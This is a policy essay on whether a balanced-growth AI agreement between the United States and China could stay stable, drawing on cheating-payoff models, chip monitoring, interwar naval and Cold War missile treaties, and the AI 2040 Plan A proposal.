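Aarne and Petrie use a short calculation to argue that an agreement based on such chips could be stable. Let V be the value of winning an AI race, where keeping the present balance is worth 1. Let D be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P the chance that a country wins the race if it cheats first. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating then doesn't pay as long as

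V × (1 − D) × P < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a country will comply unless cheating gives it at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that fast detection would keep the cheater's chance of winning well below that, perhaps not far above 50 percent.

The argument is sound, but the result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. A government that valued every unit of resources equally would consider winning everything twice as valuable as keeping the half it has under the present balance, and the threshold would fall to 56 percent. With the logarithmic values from "What each side gains from a deal", winning everything is worth only about 1.08 times as much as half, so a 10 percent risk of catastrophe deters cheating even if victory is otherwise certain. Faster detection helps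 only by lowering P, and nobody has measured how much a given improvement in monitoring would lower it.

Aarne and Petrie also compare chips that report violations with chips that block them. Blocking would prevent a country from abandoning the deal overnight. But if one country secretly found a way around the restrictions, its rival's chips would stay locked while its own ran freely. With chips that only report, the rival could respond as soon as it learned of the violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on reporting to be more stable in most cases. The exception would be a breakout that became decisive within hours, which they considered implausible in 2025.

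### When progress comes from software

Counting chips reveals only part of a country's AI capability. If two countries each have a million chips and one discovers a training method three times as efficient, the balance shifts as much as if that country had secretly tripled its computing capacity.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this gap in their proposal. The special chips could enforce a cap on the size of training runs, but algorithms would continue to improve under the cap. The country with more computers could also run more AI research assistants, which would speed up its algorithmic progress. The two governments could cap measured capability instead, but they would need tests that a government could not fool by making its systems look weaker. Aarne and Petrie regard such tests as technically very difficult.

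In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They expect systems trained at a given scale to become more capable as algorithms and data improve. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a run at the legal limit in five years would be equivalent to one 32 times as large today.

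They would therefore restrict some research as well as hardware, and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions, some for uncovering secret projects and others for monitoring declared organisations or chips. Under balanced growth, research would remain legal, so inspectors would instead have to judge whether one country's ideas had become too much better than the other's.

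Better software also makes secret projects smaller. At the same rate of improvement, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides enforcement into keeping chips from leaving the control regime, preventing countries from acquiring new ones outside it, and finding capacity already hidden. It argues that as violations require less computing, finding hidden capacity becomes unmanageable first.

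A deal that was easy to verify when it began could become hard to verify within a few years, even if both countries kept to it. It would need regular revision, and probably a safety margin for hidden advantages in software. For example, if either country might have a hidden twofold advantage in algorithms, the two governments would have to keep their hardware close enough to equal that such an advantage would not be decisive.

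### Whether the injured side will respond

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection may not deter a government unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He considered world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the position that country would have had without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoring it. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001), Roberts still regarded what happens after detection as the fundamental question about compliance.

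In Gan's main example, the injured side does better by restarting its programme, which is worth 1, than by waiting, which is worth 0.6. But this depends on how dangerous a race would be. The chance of catastrophe in a race is 40 percent in the main example and 80 percent in the underlying scenario. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered a breakout at the start of the pause would rather let its rival go ahead than join in, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat would become credible after about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous, and the deal could then hold only until month 10.4.

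If the danger were milder, with a race carrying a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would be willing to restart the race from the first day. But the two countries would then gain so little from avoiding it that they would pay for hardly any monitoring, and the deal would collapse almost at once. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal would last about five months.

Evidence may also be hard to use. A government that proves a violation with stolen documents or intercepted messages may lose the source, which would make the next violation harder to find. If it keeps the evidence secret, other countries may see its response as the first breach.

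Gan assumes that every finding is true, but real intelligence is often ambiguous. If a mistaken restart also led to a race, a government with Gan's payoffs would have to be about 79 percent sure of a violation before restarting its programme, because it would be giving up a deal worth 2.5. It could act on weaker evidence if it had a smaller response. Suppose a limited response, such as delaying a shipment and speeding up its own research slightly, lowered its payoff by 0.2 if the alarm was false and raised it by 0.3 if the violation was real. That response would be worthwhile at 40 percent confidence, and it might come months before the government was sure enough to restart.

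## What past agreements on force levels show

Governments have previously had to choose between a limited response and a full arms race. Since 1922, great powers have agreed several times to limit the size of some of their forces relative to one another.

| Agreement | What it balanced | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and London naval treaties, 1922–36 | Warship tonnage | Spies and newspapers | Japan gave notice |
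| Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935–39 | Total fleet tonnage | Spies and naval attachés | Germany denounced it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972–2002 | Missile defences | Satellites | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987–2019 | One class of missile, at zero | Inspections until 2001, then satellites | The United States withdrew, alleging a violation |
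| New START, 2011–26 | Deployed long-range nuclear forces | Inspections until 2020, shared data until 2023, satellites | It expired |

All five agreements ended openly. No party secretly built up a decisive advantage, partly because none of these forces could have provided one quickly.

### Naval ratios between the world wars

The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Its official text, archived by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), allowed 525,000 tons each to the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy. The limits for the three largest navies were therefore in the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so one extra ship of that size would have added about 7 percent to the American allowance or 11 percent to Japan's.

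A ship of that size took years to build. Coe and Vaynman quote British, American and French officials who were confident they would soon hear of one. A single violation could not be decisive, and the injured side would have had time to build a ship of its own.

Japan had its own reasons for accepting the smaller share. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet, while moderates at home worried about the cost of a naval race. Many Japanese officers had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, which they considered the minimum for defeating a fleet that had crossed the Pacific. In return for accepting 60 percent, Japan got a promise that the United States and Britain would build no new fortifications in much of the western Pacific,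 so the balance depended on distance and bases as well as ships.

The treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand). Navies responded by building cruisers just within both limits, which shifted the competition from capital ships to cruisers.

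The London Treaty of 1930 extended naval limits to the smaller warships of the United States, Britain and Japan. According to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the parties also agreed to lay down no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. But France and Italy did not accept the limits on smaller ships, and Britain worried about what they might build.

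Article 21, the "escalator" clause, dealt with this worry. If a country thought that new construction by an outsider threatened its security, it could raise its limit in a category of ship after telling the others by how much and why. The others could then make a proportionate increase. Suppose Britain could have 100,000 tons in some category and Japan 70,000. If Britain added 20,000 tons because of new Italian construction, Japan could add 14,000.

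This was an early rule for balanced growth that the parties agreed on before they needed it. But it could spread a local rivalry. Japan could build 14,000 more tons in response to Italian ships that did not threaten it, and the United States could then build more.

By late November 1934 Japan was about to denounce the Washington Treaty, and The Harvard Crimson (1934) carried a report from London on British efforts to avert a naval race. Japan gave formal notice in December, which ended the treaty two years later. It now wanted equal limits for all the major navies, and since 1931 its army had been expanding in China against American and British wishes. The other parties had no violation to punish, because the treaty allowed any party to leave. The notice period also let every party know in advance when the last round of dealings under the treaty would end, and the navies used that time to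 design the ships they would build afterwards.

The United States, Britain and France signed a successor treaty in 1936. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* does not list Japan among the parties. The treaty dropped ratios and relied more on openness. Each country had to declare its building programme every year. If it made an important change to a declared design, it had to inform the others and then wait four months before laying the keel, according to the text at the National Library of New Zealand. The delay guaranteed rivals some time to respond, and two governments could apply the same rule to large data centres or training runs.

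In 1937 Japan began building the battleship Yamato, which was nearly twice the old size limit. Foreign navies found it much easier to count ships than to measure them. They knew Japan was building very large ships, but they did not learn the Yamato's true size until well into the war.

### Germany at 35 percent

The closest precedent for balanced growth is the agreement that Britain and Germany made in June 1935. It limited total German tonnage to 35 percent of that of the British Commonwealth's fleets, and NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* describes the ratio as a "permanent relationship". The agreement set no fixed ceiling, so Germany's limit rose as the Commonwealth's fleets grew. If the Commonwealth had 1.2 million tons, Germany could have 420,000, and if the Commonwealth added 100,000, Germany could add 35,000.

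But Germany started far below 35 percent, because the Treaty of Versailles had left it with a very small navy. Its fleet could therefore grow much faster than Britain's for years without breaking the agreement. In effect, Britain accepted a large shift in power in return for a promise that the shift would stop at an agreed point.

The *Anglo-German Naval Agreement* also made a dangerous exception to the ratio for submarines. Germany could have as much submarine tonnage as the whole Commonwealth, provided that its total fleet stayed within 35 percent. Britain had few submarines but depended on imports by sea, so even a small German submarine force could do great harm. Germany announced in December 1938 that it would use this right.

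Germany also cheated on the size of individual ships. It had accepted the 35,000-ton limit and declared that the battleship Bismarck complied, but built it at nearly 42,000 tons. The extra tonnage made the ship stronger without changing the balance between the fleets.

Hitler denounced the agreement on 28 April 1939, four weeks after Britain had promised to defend Poland. The German government argued in WW2DB's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* that it had offered the ratio on condition that Britain follow a friendly policy. The British government answered in WW2DB's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* that the text contained no such condition and that both governments had called the agreement "permanent and definite". Britain had the better legal argument, but it had no penalty left that Hitler feared,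 since its strongest threat was to build more ships and it was already doing so.

The agreement may not have restrained Germany much even while it lasted. According to a British assessment from before the denunciation, quoted in Knowledge (XXG)'s *Anglo-German Naval Agreement*, Germany was unlikely to go far beyond the agreed figure in the next few years because it was short of raw materials and foreign currency and was giving priority to its army and air force. The agreement still had some value, according to the assessment, because denouncing it would leave Britain unsure whether Germany was aiming for parity.

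Germany had not reached 35 percent when war began, so the agreement never tested whether a rising power will stay at an agreed ratio once it could exceed it, which is the most important question for balanced growth.

### Missile treaties and their violations

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear missiles. They agreed on a similar freeze in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which ended in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites that had since made it possible to count missile silos. But this freeze covered the number of launchers, not the number of warheads on each missile. Both governments then fitted many missiles with several warheads, which makes striking first more tempting, so the balance could become less stable even while both complied fully.

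The ABM Treaty, signed at the same time, limited missile defences to keep both sides vulnerable to retaliation. The Soviet Union broke it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The radar could have helped guide a nationwide defence, but was of little use without interceptors. The United States complained for years, kept the treaty and went on negotiating others. In 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

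Egel and Vaynman (2021) use this case in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* to argue that cheating need not destroy an agreement or prevent the next one. They also cite SALT II, the 1979 follow-on agreement, which the Soviet Union violated by developing a new missile and encrypting test data. That example is weaker because the United States never ratified SALT II and stopped observing its limits in 1986, partly in response to the Soviet violations.

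The ABM Treaty survived a Soviet violation but ended when American aims changed. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller nuclear powers, and Russia could not make it reconsider.

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors could then have visited sensitive American factories. The two sides settled for narrower inspections and destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

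Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. With no inspectors to help settle it, the dispute lasted five years, until the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Withdrawal was a poor punishment because it also freed Russia from the ban it was accused of breaking.

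A ban also makes each violation matter more. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance less when both sides already have many. This gives balanced growth an advantage over prohibition, at least for weapons that work in large numbers.

Egel and Vaynman think treaty designers have learned from such cases. Parties to older treaties usually punished a violation by matching it or withdrawing, and either response could end the deal. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran instead included "snapback" sanctions, which the other parties could restore without leaving the agreement and lift again once Iran complied. Three European governments triggered them in 2025, but Iran did not return to compliance. The mechanism would be even weaker between equal powers, because neither could count on other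 countries to join in sanctions.

The American Academy of Arts & Sciences judges the American record more favourably, arguing that steady verification and timely responses helped prevent Russia from gaining a clear military advantage through its violations. If so, these responses helped protect the balance of forces even when they failed to save the treaty.

### New START and what followed

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A hundred extra warheads, about 6 percent over the limit, would have been far too few to disarm a rival with submarines at sea.

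Verification under the treaty ended before its limits did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that it could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The Republic reported that the Kremlin still promised to respect the limits. A month later Moscow stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests, according to a senior Russian diplomat quoted in Isachenkov's *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (2023).

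Washington responded in kind, withholding its own data and later its notifications. Repeated dealings are supposed to produce measured responses like this, but each step left both governments knowing less about the other's forces, which made the remaining limits harder to enforce. An injured party would do better to withhold a shipment or a licence than the information the deal depends on.

In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia asked the United States to do the same and not to upset the balance, in particular by expanding its missile defences (Fakti.bg's *US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026)). President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but did not take it up.

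New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, as the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reports. American and Russian officials had reportedly discussed observing the limits informally for at least six months, but the Kremlin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal. Russia then declared that the two sides were no longer bound. By December there were still no negotiations on new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

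The main American objection concerned China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that a deal ignoring this growth would make the United States less safe. A ratio between two powers means less to both once a third is arming quickly. New START had nothing like the London Treaty's escalator clause, which was meant for this situation.

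On 19 November 2026, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). That morning Trump told Fox News that China was willing to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000. By early 2025 estimates, that would reduce the American lead in stockpiled warheads from about six to one to a little under three to one. Like Japan in 1934, China seems to object less to a limit than to being held at its present share.

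The Arms Control Association would start with a freeze on the size of nuclear forces and a promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. The promise matters because New START never limited warheads in storage. The American stockpile is more than twice the old limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, so the United States could exceed that limit without building new weapons. Russia also has warheads in reserve.

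### How rivals respond to each other

Agreements to limit force levels are unusual. Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare" and attribute this to the risk that inspections will expose military secrets. The arms races they examine account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Egel and Vaynman call arms control a robust and long-standing tool, but they define it more broadly, as any military cooperation between potential enemies meant to lower the risk or cost of war. Both descriptions are fair, because rivals often agree on hotlines and notifications but seldom limit their main forces.

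Reciprocity does not require a treaty, and political scientists have looked for it in everyday relations between great powers. Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) studies the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 into the late 1980s. It uses three collections of events data, in which researchers rate reported actions, such as a threat or a trade agreement, by how hostile or cooperative they are. This gives six series to follow, one for each country's actions towards each of the other two.

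Their method, vector autoregression, estimates how far each series depends on its own past and on the past of the others. In its simplest form, for two countries A and B, the equation for A is

Aₜ = b × Aₜ₋₁ + c × Bₜ₋₁ + other influences

Here Aₜ is how cooperatively A treats B in period t, and Bₜ₋₁ is how cooperatively B treated A in the period before. A large b means that A mostly carries on as before. A positive c means that A reciprocates, becoming friendlier or more hostile after B does the same.

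Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among all three countries, whose relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". Bureaucratic routine also partly explains how such governments behave, so one friendly gesture may have little effect if the other side's officials carry on as before.

The finding supports one assumption behind Forethought's proposal, that great powers notice how a rival treats them and respond in kind. It is weaker evidence that retaliation can enforce a limit on forces, because most of the events are diplomatic, and issuing a sharp statement is much easier than matching a rival's missiles. Also, if a threat of retaliation works perfectly, no retaliation happens, so there is none in the data to measure.

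Governments may not respond to every provocation either. In *The Limits of Reciprocity*, Lebovic (2003) used two standard event datasets to estimate how much hostility the United States and the Soviet Union would tolerate before retaliation became likely. He used a probit model, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here retaliation, changes with conditions.

Tolerating small excesses over the agreed force levels keeps a false alarm from starting a long exchange of punishments, but it also lets a government cheat every year by staying just below the threshold for a response. Governments that forgave each year's excess would still need to respond to the accumulated total.

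### Whether the treaties changed anything

If governments signed only agreements to do what they already intended, good compliance would be little evidence that the agreements constrained them. The strategist Colin Gray went further in *House of Cards* (1992), arguing that rivals can get arms control only when they do not need it. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) is also sceptical, drawing on cases from a century of American practice.

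Governments can also use treaties to compete. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states often pursue their own advantage through negotiations while speaking of peace. The United States, for example, favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Such a treaty may hold for a while because it suits the side that designed it, but the other side will have less reason to renew it.

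Egel and Vaynman reply that states have signed agreements when relations were bad as well as good, and cite the INF Treaty of 1987 as an example from a tense period. The example is only partly convincing, since relations had begun to improve under Mikhail Gorbachev by then. Soviet cheating is better evidence against the strong form of the objection, that states sign only what they already intend to do, because a government that had done so would have had no reason to cheat.

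What governments do when a limit ends also shows whether it had restrained them. The London Treaty's ban on new capital ships ran out at the end of 1936. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, and Japan started the Yamato that November. Neither country would have built so quickly if the treaty had only required what that country already wanted. The INF Treaty also had a visible effect, because both sides destroyed modern missiles they had recently deployed. The Anglo-German agreement had much less effect because Germany was still below its ceiling.

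Some of these treaties restrained their parties. But governments chose which forces to limit, and they usually chose forces that a rival could count and where a small violation could not give a decisive advantage. Their compliance is therefore a poor guide to how they would behave under a limit on something easier to hide and more tempting to build.

### What was easier about ships and missiles

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared past successes and failures of arms control to judge the prospects for AI. They conclude that success depends partly on whether states want a limit, after weighing a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and partly on whether political and social conditions make a limit feasible. Advanced AI does badly on the first condition because it promises great military value and most people who use it do not find it horrible.

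Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that a limit on a technology with both civilian and military uses is easier to agree on if outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one, and if the technology is not spread through the whole economy and the armed forces. Battleships had no civilian equivalent, and inspectors could tell long-range missiles from ordinary goods by their appearance. AI is hard to limit on both counts, for the reasons given in "Detecting a violation in time to answer it".

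A treaty could count data centres, the part of AI most like a battleship, in roughly the way the Washington Treaty counted ships. But better software can suddenly double what a data centre achieves, and no navy could double a battleship's tonnage that fast.

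## Keeping the balance when growth accelerates

Between the world wars, an admiralty that learned of a rival's new battleship three months late had lost very little, because the ship would take years to finish. In AI, a three-month delay can be a small handicap or a hopeless one, depending on how fast capability grows. If one side trails the other by a fixed time, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

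2^(lag / doubling time)

With a three-month lag, this gives a ratio of 1.19 if capability doubles every year, 2 if it doubles every three months, and 8 if it doubles every month.

If the doubling time fell from a year to a month, a follower would have to cut its lag from three months to about a week to hold the ratio at 1.19. A deal therefore has to specify whether it fixes the lag or the ratio.

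*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, puts the current doubling time at seven months for software development and five months for cybersecurity. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, says that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. These figures imply an American lead of at most 1.8 to 3.3 times in software and 2.3 to 5.3 times in cybersecurity. The same lag in months would produce a larger lead if progress sped up, though a twofold lead in one skill does not make a country twice as strong.

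Small differences in growth rates also compound. If two sides start equal and one doubles its capabilities every six months while the other takes seven, the first will be 1.8 times as capable after three years. If both grew ten times as fast, the same gap would open in under four months.

### Growth that speeds up

So far the doubling time has been constant. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) explains why AI might keep shortening it. For most of the past 10,000 years growth accelerated, because richer societies supported more people, who produced more goods and ideas. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it by letting a country turn output directly into more workers. Davidson, writing for Open Philanthropy, judged growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 plausible but far from certain, partly because a few tasks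 machines cannot do might hold up all the others.

Davidson also wrote *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the article behind the outgrowing argument described earlier. It models accelerating growth with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. The larger economy always grows faster. Suppose a leader starts at 100 and its rival at 80, with k set so that they initially grow by 5 and 4 percent a year.

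| Year | Leader | Rival | Ratio | Leader's output if it kept the ratio at 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 133 | 1.5 | 167 |
| 15 | 400 | 200 | 2 | 250 |
| 18 | 1,000 | 286 | 3.5 | 357 |
| 19 | 2,000 | 333 | 6 | 417 |

The formula gives infinite output in year 20, so it must break down before then. But the last column shows a problem for balanced growth that appears much earlier. Keeping to the original ratio takes a sixth of the leader's output in year 10 and almost four-fifths in year 19. The leader's promise therefore becomes much harder to keep than it was at the start, even though neither side has cheated.

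The table leaves out trade and shared technology between the two economies. If they trade freely and share technology, they grow more like a single economy, and this gap need not open. The leader might also be unable to do without trade, since no country can make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. Forethought replies that a leader with more than half of world output could accept the loss. If a break in trade cut every economy's output to a third of its previous level, an economy that doubled every 30 years would need 48 years to recover, one that doubled every year would need 19 months, and one that doubled every week would need 11 days. Fast growth thus weakens the threat of withholding supplies, which is one of the milder punishments available to the injured side.

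Another objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25, so the partners may prefer never to start. Davidson doubts that this risk would restrain a single country, because its government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

The best reason to doubt the argument is still that technology spreads, and a country could stop this only with a large, coordinated effort. Davidson thinks the most likely such effort would be the United States and its allies extending today's export controls on chips. China might therefore see any tightening of those controls as the start of an attempt to outgrow it, whatever the United States intended.

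### The time governments need

Suppose inspectors take three months to find a violation, and the other government takes two months to decide on a response and three more to carry it out. During those eight months, the cheater's capability doubles twice as fast as agreed, while the other government keeps to the deal.

| Agreed doubling time | Cheater's lead after eight months | Longest delay that keeps the lead below 1.5 |
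|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.3 times | 14 months |
| 12 months | 1.6 times | 7 months |
| 6 months | 2.5 times | 3.5 months |
| 2 months | 16 times | 5 weeks |

Eight months would be quick for a government to act. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an American AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, or 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House if the president vetoes it. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and after November's elections the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. By contrast, Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

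The two powers could save decision-making time by agreeing on their responses in advance, as the naval powers did with the London Treaty's escalator clause. Detection and action would still take time, and equipment for monitoring data centres does not yet exist in the form a deal would need.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed proposal for handling this problem. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released it in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). It is a year-by-year story in which the United States makes wise choices and China follows its own interests. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation and "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the story, Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

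The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Under the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips in the late 2020s and trace existing ones through sales records and power use. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors install monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to develop. In the early 2030s, AI companies train stronger systems under a shared limit. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses at systems about as able as the best human experts and uses them to work out how to make stronger ones safe. If that work succeeds, governments hand some powers to AI systems around 2040, including control of nuclear weapons.

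The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and they calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on slow progress in software. A country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips would keep about a 67th of its computing capacity. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third every year, the hidden chips could do after about four years what the whole stock could do at the start. Plan A therefore tries to slow advances in algorithms and lets most progress come from adding chips.

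Kokotajlo said in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. The planners give governments a 5 to 20 percent chance of adopting something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if they do. Semafor likened the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set politics and greed aside.

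### Steps set by capability

Plan A sets a ceiling on AI capability, which both governments raise together once they judge the next level safe. If a treaty instead raised the ceiling every January, the size of each step would depend on the pace of progress. If capability doubled yearly, each step would be twofold. If it doubled every three months, companies could be ready for a 16-fold step, and if it doubled monthly, a step of about 4,000-fold. The steps would therefore grow just when large steps are most dangerous.

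When steps are a fixed size, faster growth puts more pressure on the reviewers. If capability doubles every month, they must either finish a review each month or make the companies wait. The side that reaches the ceiling first can use the wait to prepare for the next step, and a side that benefits from delay can dispute the test results. The ceiling also depends on capability tests that developers cannot fool, which Aarne and Petrie consider very difficult to design.

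Fist and colleagues suggest a softer rule. Once AI research becomes automated enough to pose severe risks, companies would move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. A government might accept this more readily than a halt, since its companies could keep earning. But companies would still have the computers and could quickly move them back to forbidden research.

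### Helping the side that falls behind

If one power doubles its capability every six months and its rival every seven, the ratio between them grows by about 22 percent a year. To restore the ratio without slowing down, the faster side would have to give its rival that much extra capability every year. Plan A does this mainly by requiring companies to publish their algorithms, though not their trained models, and letting anyone use the published methods within the limits.

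Hardware shares would change too. Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, reports that the United States would go from 80 percent of the world's computing capacity before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, China from 8 to 20 percent, and other countries from 12 to 45 percent. China would go from a tenth of the American level to more than half.

This is probably the main attraction for Beijing, because Alexander expects China to prefer an enforced tie to a race it is losing. For the same reason, Washington would be hard to persuade. If the deal collapsed, China would have better chips, the same algorithms as the United States, and its existing advantage in industry. Davidson fears this could lead to a global dictatorship and would prefer a version that stays closer to today's balance. A smaller transfer might satisfy both governments, but only if China expected to fall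 further behind without it.

The planners also want to stop unequal economic growth from upsetting the balance. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would be nine times as large relative to China's as it was at the start. Plan A therefore confines AI-run industry to monitored zones and lets production of robots and computing capacity grow at most fourfold a year.

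According to the LessWrong review *Plan A by AI 2040*, there is no obvious way to divide the permits that both the United States and China would accept. Equal limits per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. The reviewer expects disputes even over what counts as a robot, and suggests leaving the robot cap out of the first agreement.

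### Pausing at checkpoints

A pause gives inspectors and safety researchers time to catch up, but if chip factories keep running, the race that follows will be faster. In Gan's model, the response window shrank as computers accumulated. Davidson applies the same idea to Plan A, comparing its unused computers to dry tinder stacked inside a city with a fire outside its gates. Under the plan, total computing capacity grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

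A cheater would also have access to dangerous algorithms that companies had published but could not legally use. The number of possible cheaters would rise as more companies and countries gathered enough chips.

The LessWrong reviewer replies that the danger depends more on how well people understand AI safety when the explosion begins, and that nobody has to run it at full speed. That is a fair answer to worries about an accident, but it is much less reassuring about the balance between the two powers, because a government seeking a decisive advantage would have strong reason to go at full speed.

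Davidson would instead start by freezing chip production and letting algorithms improve slowly. If this proved unsafe, governments could add chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favours a similar plan and thinks that in many cases it could gain 15 to 30 years. The drawbacks of freezing hardware are that secret projects can steal software much more easily than chips, and that smaller systems using cleverer methods may be harder for people to understand.

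The planners are unsure how long to pause. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes them recommending a much fuller halt, which they call Plan S, to anyone who believes that a deal would be stable and that stronger AI systems early on would help little with safety. They chose Plan A partly because they expect any treaty to collapse eventually, citing the START treaties, which lasted about 30 years.

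### Responding automatically

If an intelligence explosion might take two weeks, a punishment that governments must first discuss could come too late. Plan A proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. Each country's chips would stop working unless they received regular encrypted messages from the other country. If the deal broke down, the two powers would destroy each other's new computers and return roughly to where they began.

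Davidson doubts that the injured side would carry out its threat. Suppose the United States cheats in 2040. If China destroys the American data centres, it loses its own as well, and each country is left with the chips it stored before the deal, which are split about ten to one in America's favour. China would fall from 57 percent of the American level to 10 percent, so it would do better to join the race. The United States would improve its relative position by carrying out the same threat, so the scheme deters China more than it deters the United States.

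The damage would also go far beyond data centres. A cheater that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild, so the injured side would have to destroy those too, and by then they might make up most of the cheater's economy. If there were a third strong power, such as Europe, the United States might depend on China to disable European computers, and would have no way to stop China and Europe if they cheated together.

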